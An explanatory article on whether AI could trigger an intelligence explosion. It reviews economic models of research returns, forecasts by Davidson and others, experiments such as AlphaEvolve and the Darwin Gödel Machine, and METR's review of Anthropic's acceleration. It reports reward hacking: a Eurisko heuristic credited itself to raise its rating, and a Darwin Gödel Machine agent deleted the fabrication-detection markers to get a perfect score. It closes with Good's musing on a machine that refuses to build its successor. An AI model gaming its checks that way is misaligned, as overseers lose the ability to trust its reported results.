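People often call Christiano's view "slow take-off", but *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that this kind of take-off may be the faster one, and recommends the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Christiano said that a slower take-off means AI has a larger effect sooner. Yudkowsky objected that this is true only relative to the date of superintelligence. Measured from today, people who expect a smooth take-off usually expect the large effects later than he does.

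*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports Tom Davidson's forecast, in which progress is continuous. AI systems go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within another year. That last step could be fast enough to count as a hard take-off, even though no single advance is much larger than the one before.

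The newer definition of an intelligence explosion concerns only the pace of progress, so it covers both smooth and sharp versions. A government with four months to respond would not gain much time from learning that progress was smooth. It might gain some from seeing earlier, weaker systems, if their developers had let outsiders see what those systems could do.

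## Models of research: returns to effort and the need for computing power

The exponent *k* in the growth equation determines whether progress speeds up, but the discussion so far does not give its value. Economists who study research can estimate a similar quantity and use it to test Good's claim against data.

### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the standard model in 1995. Applied to AI, it reads

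d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *R*^λ.

Here *A* is software efficiency. When it doubles, a developer needs half as much computation for the same result. *R* is research effort, for example the number of researchers.

The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is zero, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, the percentage falls as the software gets better. The exponent λ measures how well people can do research in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is ½, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

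Now suppose that AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. With suitable units the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β+λ),

which is the growth equation with *k* = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if the ratio *r* = λ/β exceeds 1. Economists call *r* the returns to research. It is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

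Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(λ(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before. In the table, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35 per cent longer | 14.5 years | 53 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 21 per cent shorter | 1.5 months | 4.4 years |

Efficiency rises without limit in all three rows, but only the last row shows an explosion, where efficiency would become infinite after just under five years.

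*r* determines whether the doublings get shorter or longer, and λ determines by how much. If *r* is 1.5 but λ is only 0.3, each doubling is 7 per cent shorter than the last and ten of them take 7.5 years. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* cites a July 2026 report by the economist Phil Trammell for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

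### Estimates of r

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted the equation to several kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. They estimated *r* at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, which is below the threshold of 1 but not by enough to rule 1 out.

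The estimate of *r* depends heavily on the method. A quicker method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish, this gives 55 per cent divided by 23 per cent, or about 2.4, which is well above the threshold.

For four other fields they had only an average rate of improvement over a period of years. They measured effort by counting the authors publishing on each subject, and combined this with deliberately vague starting assumptions about β and λ.

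| Field | Middle estimate of *r* | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test logical conditions) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All the middle estimates are above 1, but three of the four intervals extend below 1. Erdil and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because they had so little data that they could hardly test whether the equation fits.

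They also warn that nobody knows the right measure of effort. In a new field, the number of specialists can grow much faster than the number of people doing relevant work, and a faster-growing measure gives a lower *r*. But researchers have also had more and more computing power for experiments, and an estimate that counts only people credits them with what the computers contributed, which makes *r* too high.

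Bloom and colleagues estimated *r* at about 0.32 for the whole US economy, using data on productivity and the number of researchers. When Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data, they could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The two series rise together so steadily that 66 yearly observations contain about as much information on β and λ separately as three independent observations would.

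These figures make Good's explosion look possible for software, and more likely than if software research resembled the rest of the economy, but they don't establish that *r* is above 1.

### How fast and how far

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that AI systems able to do all AI research could overcome diminishing returns and set off a runaway feedback loop, even without more chips. Their report draws heavily on estimates by Besiroglu and his colleagues at Epoch AI, so it is not an independent measurement of *r*.

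Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a similar model to simulate what would follow. Their simulation starts when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They assume that hardware then stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe.

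They started from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusted it step by step:

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also produces more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve systems after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer make easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
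| Improvements will have become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Each adjustment requires a good deal of judgement, and leaving out any of the last three would raise the result considerably. Davidson and Houlden therefore used a wide range for *r*, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They also assumed that *r* falls steadily as software approaches its limits, which they put at between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times its starting efficiency.

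Their results are probabilities that the simulation compresses several years of AI progress, at recent rates, into a short period.

| Amount of progress | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60 per cent | About 40 per cent |
| At least 10 years | About 20 per cent | About 10 per cent |

Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, to ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden say that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". But they stand by a broader conclusion that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI.

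The 60 per cent figure depends less on self-reinforcing growth than it may appear to. The model assumes that software progress initially jumps to a median of eight times its recent pace when AI takes over the research. It also assumes that software accounts for half of all AI progress, so eight years of software progress in one year amounts to four years of total progress, even if the pace never increases again. With the median value for every parameter, software's doubling time falls by only about an eighth before it starts to rise, so most of the gain comes from the initial jump.

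The size of that jump is uncertain. In a survey, five AI researchers expected such systems to speed up AI progress by between two and 20 times. Davidson and Houlden's equation gives a 15-fold speed-up in software progress from 900 times as much labour, but they chose a median of eight to be cautious.

Whether any of these outcomes would be a hard take-off depends on how far the machines surpass people. Davidson and Houlden illustrate six years of progress with estimates by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A company might start with 30,000 automated researchers as good as a top human expert and end with 30 million that are further ahead of that expert, by a factor of about three, than the expert is ahead of a typical one. Three years of progress would achieve much less. Davidson and Houlden's model therefore puts the chance of a hard take-off somewhere between 10 and 40 per cent, assuming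 that AI can already do all the research and that people let it run without interruption.

### When research needs experiments

If software improvements multiply the number of AI researchers on fixed hardware, each has less computing power for experiments. How much this slows progress depends on whether thinking can replace experiments.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio between two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. When σ is high, one input can easily replace the other, as gas heating can replace electric heating. When σ is zero, the inputs must be used in a fixed ratio. A firm with ten taxis, for example, gains nothing by putting an eleventh driver on the same shift.

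The next table shows how much this matters. In the first three rows, labour and compute contribute equally at the start, and compute stays fixed. The second column gives the increase in research effort when labour grows 900-fold, as in Davidson and Houlden's scenario. The last column repeats the earlier calculation for *r* = 1.5, with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes a year.

| σ | Increase in research effort | Time for ten doublings |
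|---|---|---|
| ½ | 2 times | 102 years |
| 1 | 30 times | 18 years |
| 2 | 240 times | 8 years |
| Research needs no compute | 900 times | 4.4 years |

With σ at ½, even unlimited labour would only double research effort. With the same β and λ, progress explodes in less than five years in the last row but slows over a century in the first.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the general conditions for explosive growth. If σ is above 1, growth explodes whenever *r* is above 1, as before. If σ is 1, only part of λ counts, in proportion to labour's share of research effort. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if β is negative, which means that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. In that case a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this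 fairly implausible.

### Evidence from four companies

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. If companies respond to such a price change by using much more computing power per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. On this reasoning, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

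But a useful experiment in 2024 may have needed a much larger model than one in 2014. In a second version of the analysis, the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages because the models grew so much. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

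The same 27 yearly observations thus imply either that the need for compute would hardly hold back an explosion or that it would prevent one. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions, though they say the data are better for the first. However, if the first were correct, adding the amount of training compute to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer. It changed the answer completely, which counts somewhat in favour of the second version.

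Neither result is strong. For lack of data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The second version requires a measurement of the number of large experiments, but this assumption fixes that number in advance. They also had to estimate many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

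### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

People who expect an explosion reply that clever researchers need fewer experiments. They can choose the most promising ideas, design better tests, and try things out on small models first. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the same hardware can run a thousand times as many useful experiments.

Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their second version, but a fixed thousandfold gain speeds up research only once and doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. For growth to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments as the software improves. They might, but nobody has shown that they would.

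Interviews with AI researchers for *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, give some support to the optimists. According to Davidson and Houlden, the researchers thought they would work 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If research needed experiments and labour in fixed proportion, the slowdown would be 90 per cent. But the researchers were guessing about a tenfold change, while Davidson and Houlden's scenario involves a 900-fold increase in labour, and a shortage of compute that is minor at first can become severe as labour grows.

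*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* offers another reply, that better software could keep shortening experiments and training runs. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same improvements raise the standard for a frontier model. If a company uses the savings to build more capable models, its hardware can run no more experiments at the new frontier than before, but if it uses them to train faster, it can run more experiments while each generation of models improves less.

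Davidson and Houlden tried a variant of their model in which part of the software progress goes into shorter training runs, and their broad conclusion stayed the same. But they kept σ at 1 throughout, which they describe as an important assumption, so their forecast doesn't cover the case where σ is below 1.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strongly today's AI systems speed up the research that produces the next ones, and avoid choosing a value for σ. They quote Good's sentence about the intelligence explosion and reply that diminishing returns or bottlenecks may prevent one.

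They look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI capabilities grow at an increasing rate without more human researchers or chips. It occurs if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

1. how much software efficiency grows for each percentage increase in research effort;
2. how much research effort grows with an increase in AI capability;
3. how much AI capability grows with software efficiency.

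Cunningham and colleagues put the first number, the returns to research, at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. Data from past models suggest that the third number is about 6.5 on this scale. The product then exceeds 1 only if each additional point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

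Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points comes to about 9 per cent a point:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09.

Since this is below 15 per cent, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration. The staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

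The fourfold figure comes from the staff's own impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Research also needs compute, so productivity at human tasks probably rises faster than research as a whole. Both points suggest the true figure is lower than 9 per cent. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably contribute more per point than earlier ones did.

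The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of yearly growth in software efficiency that range from 1.5 times for training small models to ten times for all software improvements together. With the rest of the calculation unchanged, a 1.5-fold gain raises the threshold to about 42 per cent, and a tenfold gain lowers it to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent estimate would already exceed. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute that runs AI coding systems rose a hundredfold in six months, so research effort has probably also grown faster lately, which would raise the threshold.

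"Not yet" is therefore a reasonable but weak reading of the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Growth spurts and money

Progress in AI can accelerate by itself for a while and then stop accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which training depends on two processes and AI can improve only one. Progress speeds up, then stalls until somebody improves the other. Real AI progress may follow this pattern, because AI systems are better at improvements that a computer can check quickly than at ones that need a long training run to test.

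A shortage of people may also slow research, since recursive self-improvement is weaker while some research tasks still need a human. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better AI can help. More efficient systems do more research with the same compute, while more capable ones take over tasks that only people could do before. If the tasks are complements, efficiency alone soon stops helping, because the human tasks limit overall progress. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it covers only one of the possible bottlenecks.

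Some software improvements may also depend on growing hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite Hans Gundlach and others, who found that much of the past progress in algorithms benefited large training runs more than small ones. On fixed hardware, such progress might run out. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have looked for such algorithms because they expected more chips every year, and might look for different ones if the supply stopped growing.

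Better AI brings in money, which companies can spend on more hardware to get round some of these limits. A 2026 working paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, which Cunningham and colleagues use, shows how such feedback loops can combine. In a simplified case, their strengths add up. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6 and the loops through revenue and new chips add 0.5, growth accelerates, although neither amount would be enough alone.

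But these economic loops are slower, so they make an eventual explosion more likely without making a hard take-off much more likely. They can also fail for political reasons. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Forecasters were more doubtful than Davidson and Houlden's simulation might suggest. In a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and software gains, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave 8 per cent. These figures are compatible with the simulation's 60 per cent, which assumes that AI can already do all the research.

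### The value that divides the models

All these models treat progress as the product of research effort, allow improvements to get harder to find, and let AI supply some or all of the effort. None of them implies that machines' ability to do research is enough by itself to produce an intelligence explosion. Each also allows values of *r* above and below 1.

They disagree most about how much additional AI labour achieves on fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden set σ at 1 and get a burst of progress that usually fades. One of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates points to an explosion that limited compute hardly slows, and the other points to no explosion. Cunningham and colleagues leave σ out of their calculation, but σ affects how long any acceleration they measure would last.

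From outside, it is unclear even how AI companies divide their compute between experiments and training. Whitfill and Wu assumed that training used three times as much compute as research, while Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could find out more by randomly varying the labour and compute they give research teams, using AI systems as the additional labour to save money.

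Such an experiment would need large differences between the teams. If labour and compute start out equally important, doubling the labour alone raises research effort by 33 per cent when σ is ½ and by 46 per cent when σ is 2, a difference that would be hard to detect in practice. With ten times the labour, research effort rises 1.8-fold and 4.3-fold respectively.

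## What AI systems that do AI research have shown

AI systems now do part of the research that these models describe, so researchers can also look for recursive self-improvement in what the systems have achieved. A feedback loop alone is weak evidence of an explosion. Better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out, and chips improved at a steady rate for decades. Evidence for a series like Good's would have to pass three tests:

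1. The system improves the process that produced it.
2. The improvement helps to bring about the next one.
3. The gains do not fade from round to round.

A program that discovers a drug fails all three, however clever it is. A language model that makes its successor cheaper to train passes the first, but passes the second only if the savings lead to further improvements.

### Eurisko

In the late 1970s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began work on Eurisko, a program that could change its own methods. It used heuristics, rules of thumb such as "look at the extreme cases", to look for new ideas. Lenat stored the heuristics in the same form as the ideas they worked on, so Eurisko could apply heuristics to other heuristics and keep the changes that seemed useful.

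Lenat's program Eurisko had its best-known success in a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships within a budget. Fleets that Lenat designed with Eurisko won the American championship in 1981 and, after the organisers had changed the rules, in 1982. Lenat threw out the program's bad results each morning, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit.

Some changes scored well without being improvements. One heuristic got a high rating by adding its own name to the list of heuristics credited with other successful ideas.

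AM, an earlier program of Lenat's, produced mathematical concepts by making small changes to short pieces of code. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), by Lenat and John Seely Brown, explains that this worked because a short piece of code in AM's programming language often expressed a sensible mathematical idea, so a small change often produced another one. The deeper problem was that fewer changes made sense as the code got longer. Eurisko used a notation meant to avoid this, but it also made fewer discoveries over time. Lenat decided that such programs contained too little knowledge about the world, and in 1984 he started a project to write that knowledge down by hand.

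Eurisko improved its own methods, and some improvements helped it find others. But the gains faded, even though a person was selecting the best results.

### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, also changes programs and keeps the best versions, but language models propose the changes. An automatic test scores each new version. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov and colleagues report that the system made a routine used in training Gemini, the family of models it runs on, 23 per cent faster on average. This cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers about 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide.

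The two training figures are consistent if the routine took up about 5 per cent of the training time. Making it 23 per cent faster cuts its running time by about 19 per cent, and so cuts the total training time by about 1 per cent. Even an infinitely fast routine would have saved only about 5 per cent of the total. Google would need 69 successive savings of 1 per cent to halve the training time.

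AlphaEvolve passes the first test, because Google measured a gain in its own operations. It gives little evidence on the second, because a model that costs 1 per cent less to train isn't noticeably better at finding the next saving. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that using them to improve AlphaEvolve took months.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in a May 2025 paper, is a closer match to Good's idea. It starts with a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run tests. The agent rewrites its own code, and the new version attempts a set of programming tasks. The system keeps versions that still work in an archive and picks from them when making further changes. It sometimes picks a version with a mediocre score, since that version may lead to a good one later.

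After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, a test that uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better tools for editing files and had started to write several solutions and choose among them.

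Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version did worse, which suggests that the improved agents were better than the original at improving agents. This is the most direct evidence that gains carry over into later rounds, and no comparable experiment exists for Eurisko or AlphaEvolve.

However, the language model, the tests and the rules for choosing starting points never changed. The agents improved the tools around the model, so the model's ability probably limited how far they could go. Eighty rounds on a test with a maximum score of 100 per cent also can't show whether the gains would have lasted. As with Eurisko, some of the apparent gains were false. In an experiment meant to stop agents from making up test results, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect fabrication.

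### Research without a person in charge

Later systems have taken on whole research projects. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a pipeline, described in *Nature* in March 2026, that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. It also cites AI systems that, in April 2026, found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts did. Both show that AI can do research, but they would be recursive self-improvement only if the results were used to build a better AI researcher.

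Kirgis and colleagues set a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, the part of research where AI is strongest, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge someone else's answer strictly.

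Anthropic described a similar weakness in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). It said that its Claude models could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained when Claude had to choose the goals.

### Large gains on one task

Developers report much better results on particular tasks. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Anthropic reports that its best model made the code about three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

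This figure measures the speed of the code, not the speed of research. The routine that AlphaEvolve improved had already had expert attention, so there was less left to gain. The rest of the research would also limit the overall gain, as the factory limits the chip designer. If work of this kind took 5 per cent of researchers' time and AI did it 52 times as fast, research would speed up by a factor of

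1 ÷ (0.95 + 0.05/52) ≈ 1.05.

Anthropic also publishes an index of the share of its research that AI leads. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models. If AI did that 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74 per cent, or smaller, because people have to check AI's work.

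OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes these as tasks that would take OpenAI's staff days. The claim is hard to compare with Anthropic's index because it is about the length of tasks, while the index is about the share of work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that developers report different statistics and have not agreed on a common measure, or even on what data a good one would need.

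Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes from this that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher can achieve. He adds that others at METR disagree.

One version of the reasoning assumes that coding and other work contribute equally to research and that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. A comment on Kwa's note explains that if the other work were a strict bottleneck, researchers who had spent half their time on it would never produce more than twice as much code, because they would have no use for more. The eightfold rise is thus some evidence against a strict bottleneck.

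But the result depends on the quality of the code. If AI takes three lines to do what a person did in one, the real increase in code is about 2.7-fold and the increase in research about 1.6-fold. Both increases would be smaller still if some of the code wasn't needed.

Surveys of staff may overstate how much AI helps. In a survey published in May 2026, respondents said that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026 (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

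The essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's employees reported. It says that, on a straightforward reading, Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if every technical employee could instead work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. The essay describes a gain of this size as very unlikely.

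### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A developer can avoid many of these problems by measuring how fast its models improve. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold, and it invited METR to examine the claim. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September still reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

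METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its report on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is less certain than that, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

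The estimate was higher than many had expected. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and the Opus 5.5 system card had put it at 1.5 times or more.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but called this number very uncertain and said that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Applied to a speed-up of 1.9 times, the 80 per cent share gives

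1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

By METR's central estimates, AI alone had not quite doubled the pace, though a doubling is well within the range of uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Those who used the company's most capable internal model said that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one employee is not the same as a gain for the company.

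The two figures could both be roughly right if limited compute holds research back. If labour and compute contribute equally and σ is ½, twelve times the labour with the same compute raises research effort only 1.85-fold. With σ at 1, it would rise about 3.5-fold. The match at ½ may be a coincidence, since the polls are unreliable and Anthropic's compute was growing, but the calculation shows how a large gain for individuals can become a modest one for the company.

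The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in everything else, and METR noted that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The result also depends on newer, unreleased models, which make METR's figure higher than the speed-up of 1.7 times that Anthropic had estimated in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. Epoch's index may show a different rate of progress from Anthropic's. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Anthropic's includes more coding and other tasks for agents, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics. He considers the coding tasks more relevant to a feedback loop.

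Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the cuts in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said a full account of what drives the speed-up might help other developers go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

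METR's report is still the best evidence that AI speeds up the development of better AI at a leading company. It passes the first test and, if METR is right about the causes, probably the second, since the newer models are also better assistants. But people remain in charge of the research. Staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

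The third test requires a longer record, because one year of data after October 2025 can't reliably distinguish a single jump in Anthropic's pace from the first of several. If the pace doubled once and then stayed the same, three years would bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace were twice the old rate in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, three years would bring 14 years' worth.

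### Whether the loop sustains itself

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have often underestimated AI.

The gap is smaller on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. They calculated that each point on Epoch's index would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent and estimated that it raises it by 9 per cent, so the loop would have to be less than twice as strong as it is. But their estimate used the fourfold productivity gain that Redwood Research doubts. If the same 16 points had made staff only 1.5 times as productive, each point would add about 2.5 per cent and the loop would have to be about six times as strong, which is within Naam's range. Much of the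 disagreement could therefore come from how far people trust the reports of Anthropic's employees.

Naam also questions whether success on tests carries over to real research. His later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. It measures a task's length by the time a person would need, and looks at the length at which AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For real work at OpenAI, this length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's earlier trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied.

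Naam's evidence and METR's report cover different companies and different measures, so they do not directly contradict each other. Naam says he used little of Anthropic's data because the company had not released enough detail. A model could also speed up research considerably by doing many short tasks while people handle the long ones. But tasks that take weeks include much of the planning and judgement that a machine would need to design its own successor, so slow progress on them counts against an early intelligence explosion.

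*TasteVal* (October 2026) compares AI systems with human experts on "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run. A researcher who chooses well needs fewer experiments, so the paper expresses better taste as a multiple of the available compute. Among models from GPT-5.2 onwards, this multiple doubled with every 4.6-point gain on Epoch's index.

That is close to the threshold of Cunningham and colleagues, which *TasteVal* gives more exactly as 0.154 per point. A doubling every 4.6 points corresponds to

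(ln 2) ÷ 4.6 ≈ 0.151.

Cunningham and colleagues counted only the gain from AI systems that do more research work with the same compute, so better research taste could add to that gain. Together, the two effects might sustain the loop even if neither could alone.

This holds only if AI directs the experiments and taste improves as fast at real AI companies as it does in the test. *TasteVal* assumes the second condition. If AI directs only half the spending on experiments, the gain from taste falls to about 0.075 per point. People still choose most of the goals at Anthropic, so the full gain applies to a possible future laboratory rather than to Anthropic today.

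*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (28 September 2026) reaches a conclusion between these views. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They find a coherent route to an explosion through software alone. They say productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for one, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

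Their case rests partly on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who put the returns to research, *r*, at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If AI did all the research, *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed the work, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. These conditions are demanding, and the paper describes the evidence on compute as mixed and says there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would delay progress. It also forecasts that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028, unless developers find other sources of data.

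METR's report, published five weeks later, supports the claim that AI research is speeding up. METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously limit Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

Another constraint is that training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, though developers can keep improving a model after its main training. The Indian Express reports that three of Anthropic's internal models finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. Models can finish this close together because their training overlaps. But if a run takes three months, a model that finishes in September can't have helped plan one that finishes in October,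 so a full round of improvement takes longer than the gap between models.

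## Whether the capacity to self-improve would be used

A machine that can design a better one might still not do it. In his 1962 essay, Good considered a selfish machine that would not want to replace itself with a much better one. He returned to the problem in 1965 with a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better machine because it does not want to lose its job. Both times he gave nearly the same answer, that the machine could instead improve itself by becoming larger or acquiring new equipment, until it had changed "out of all recognition". He did not think a machine needed feelings to have such motives, since a homing missile already behaves as if it were motivated.

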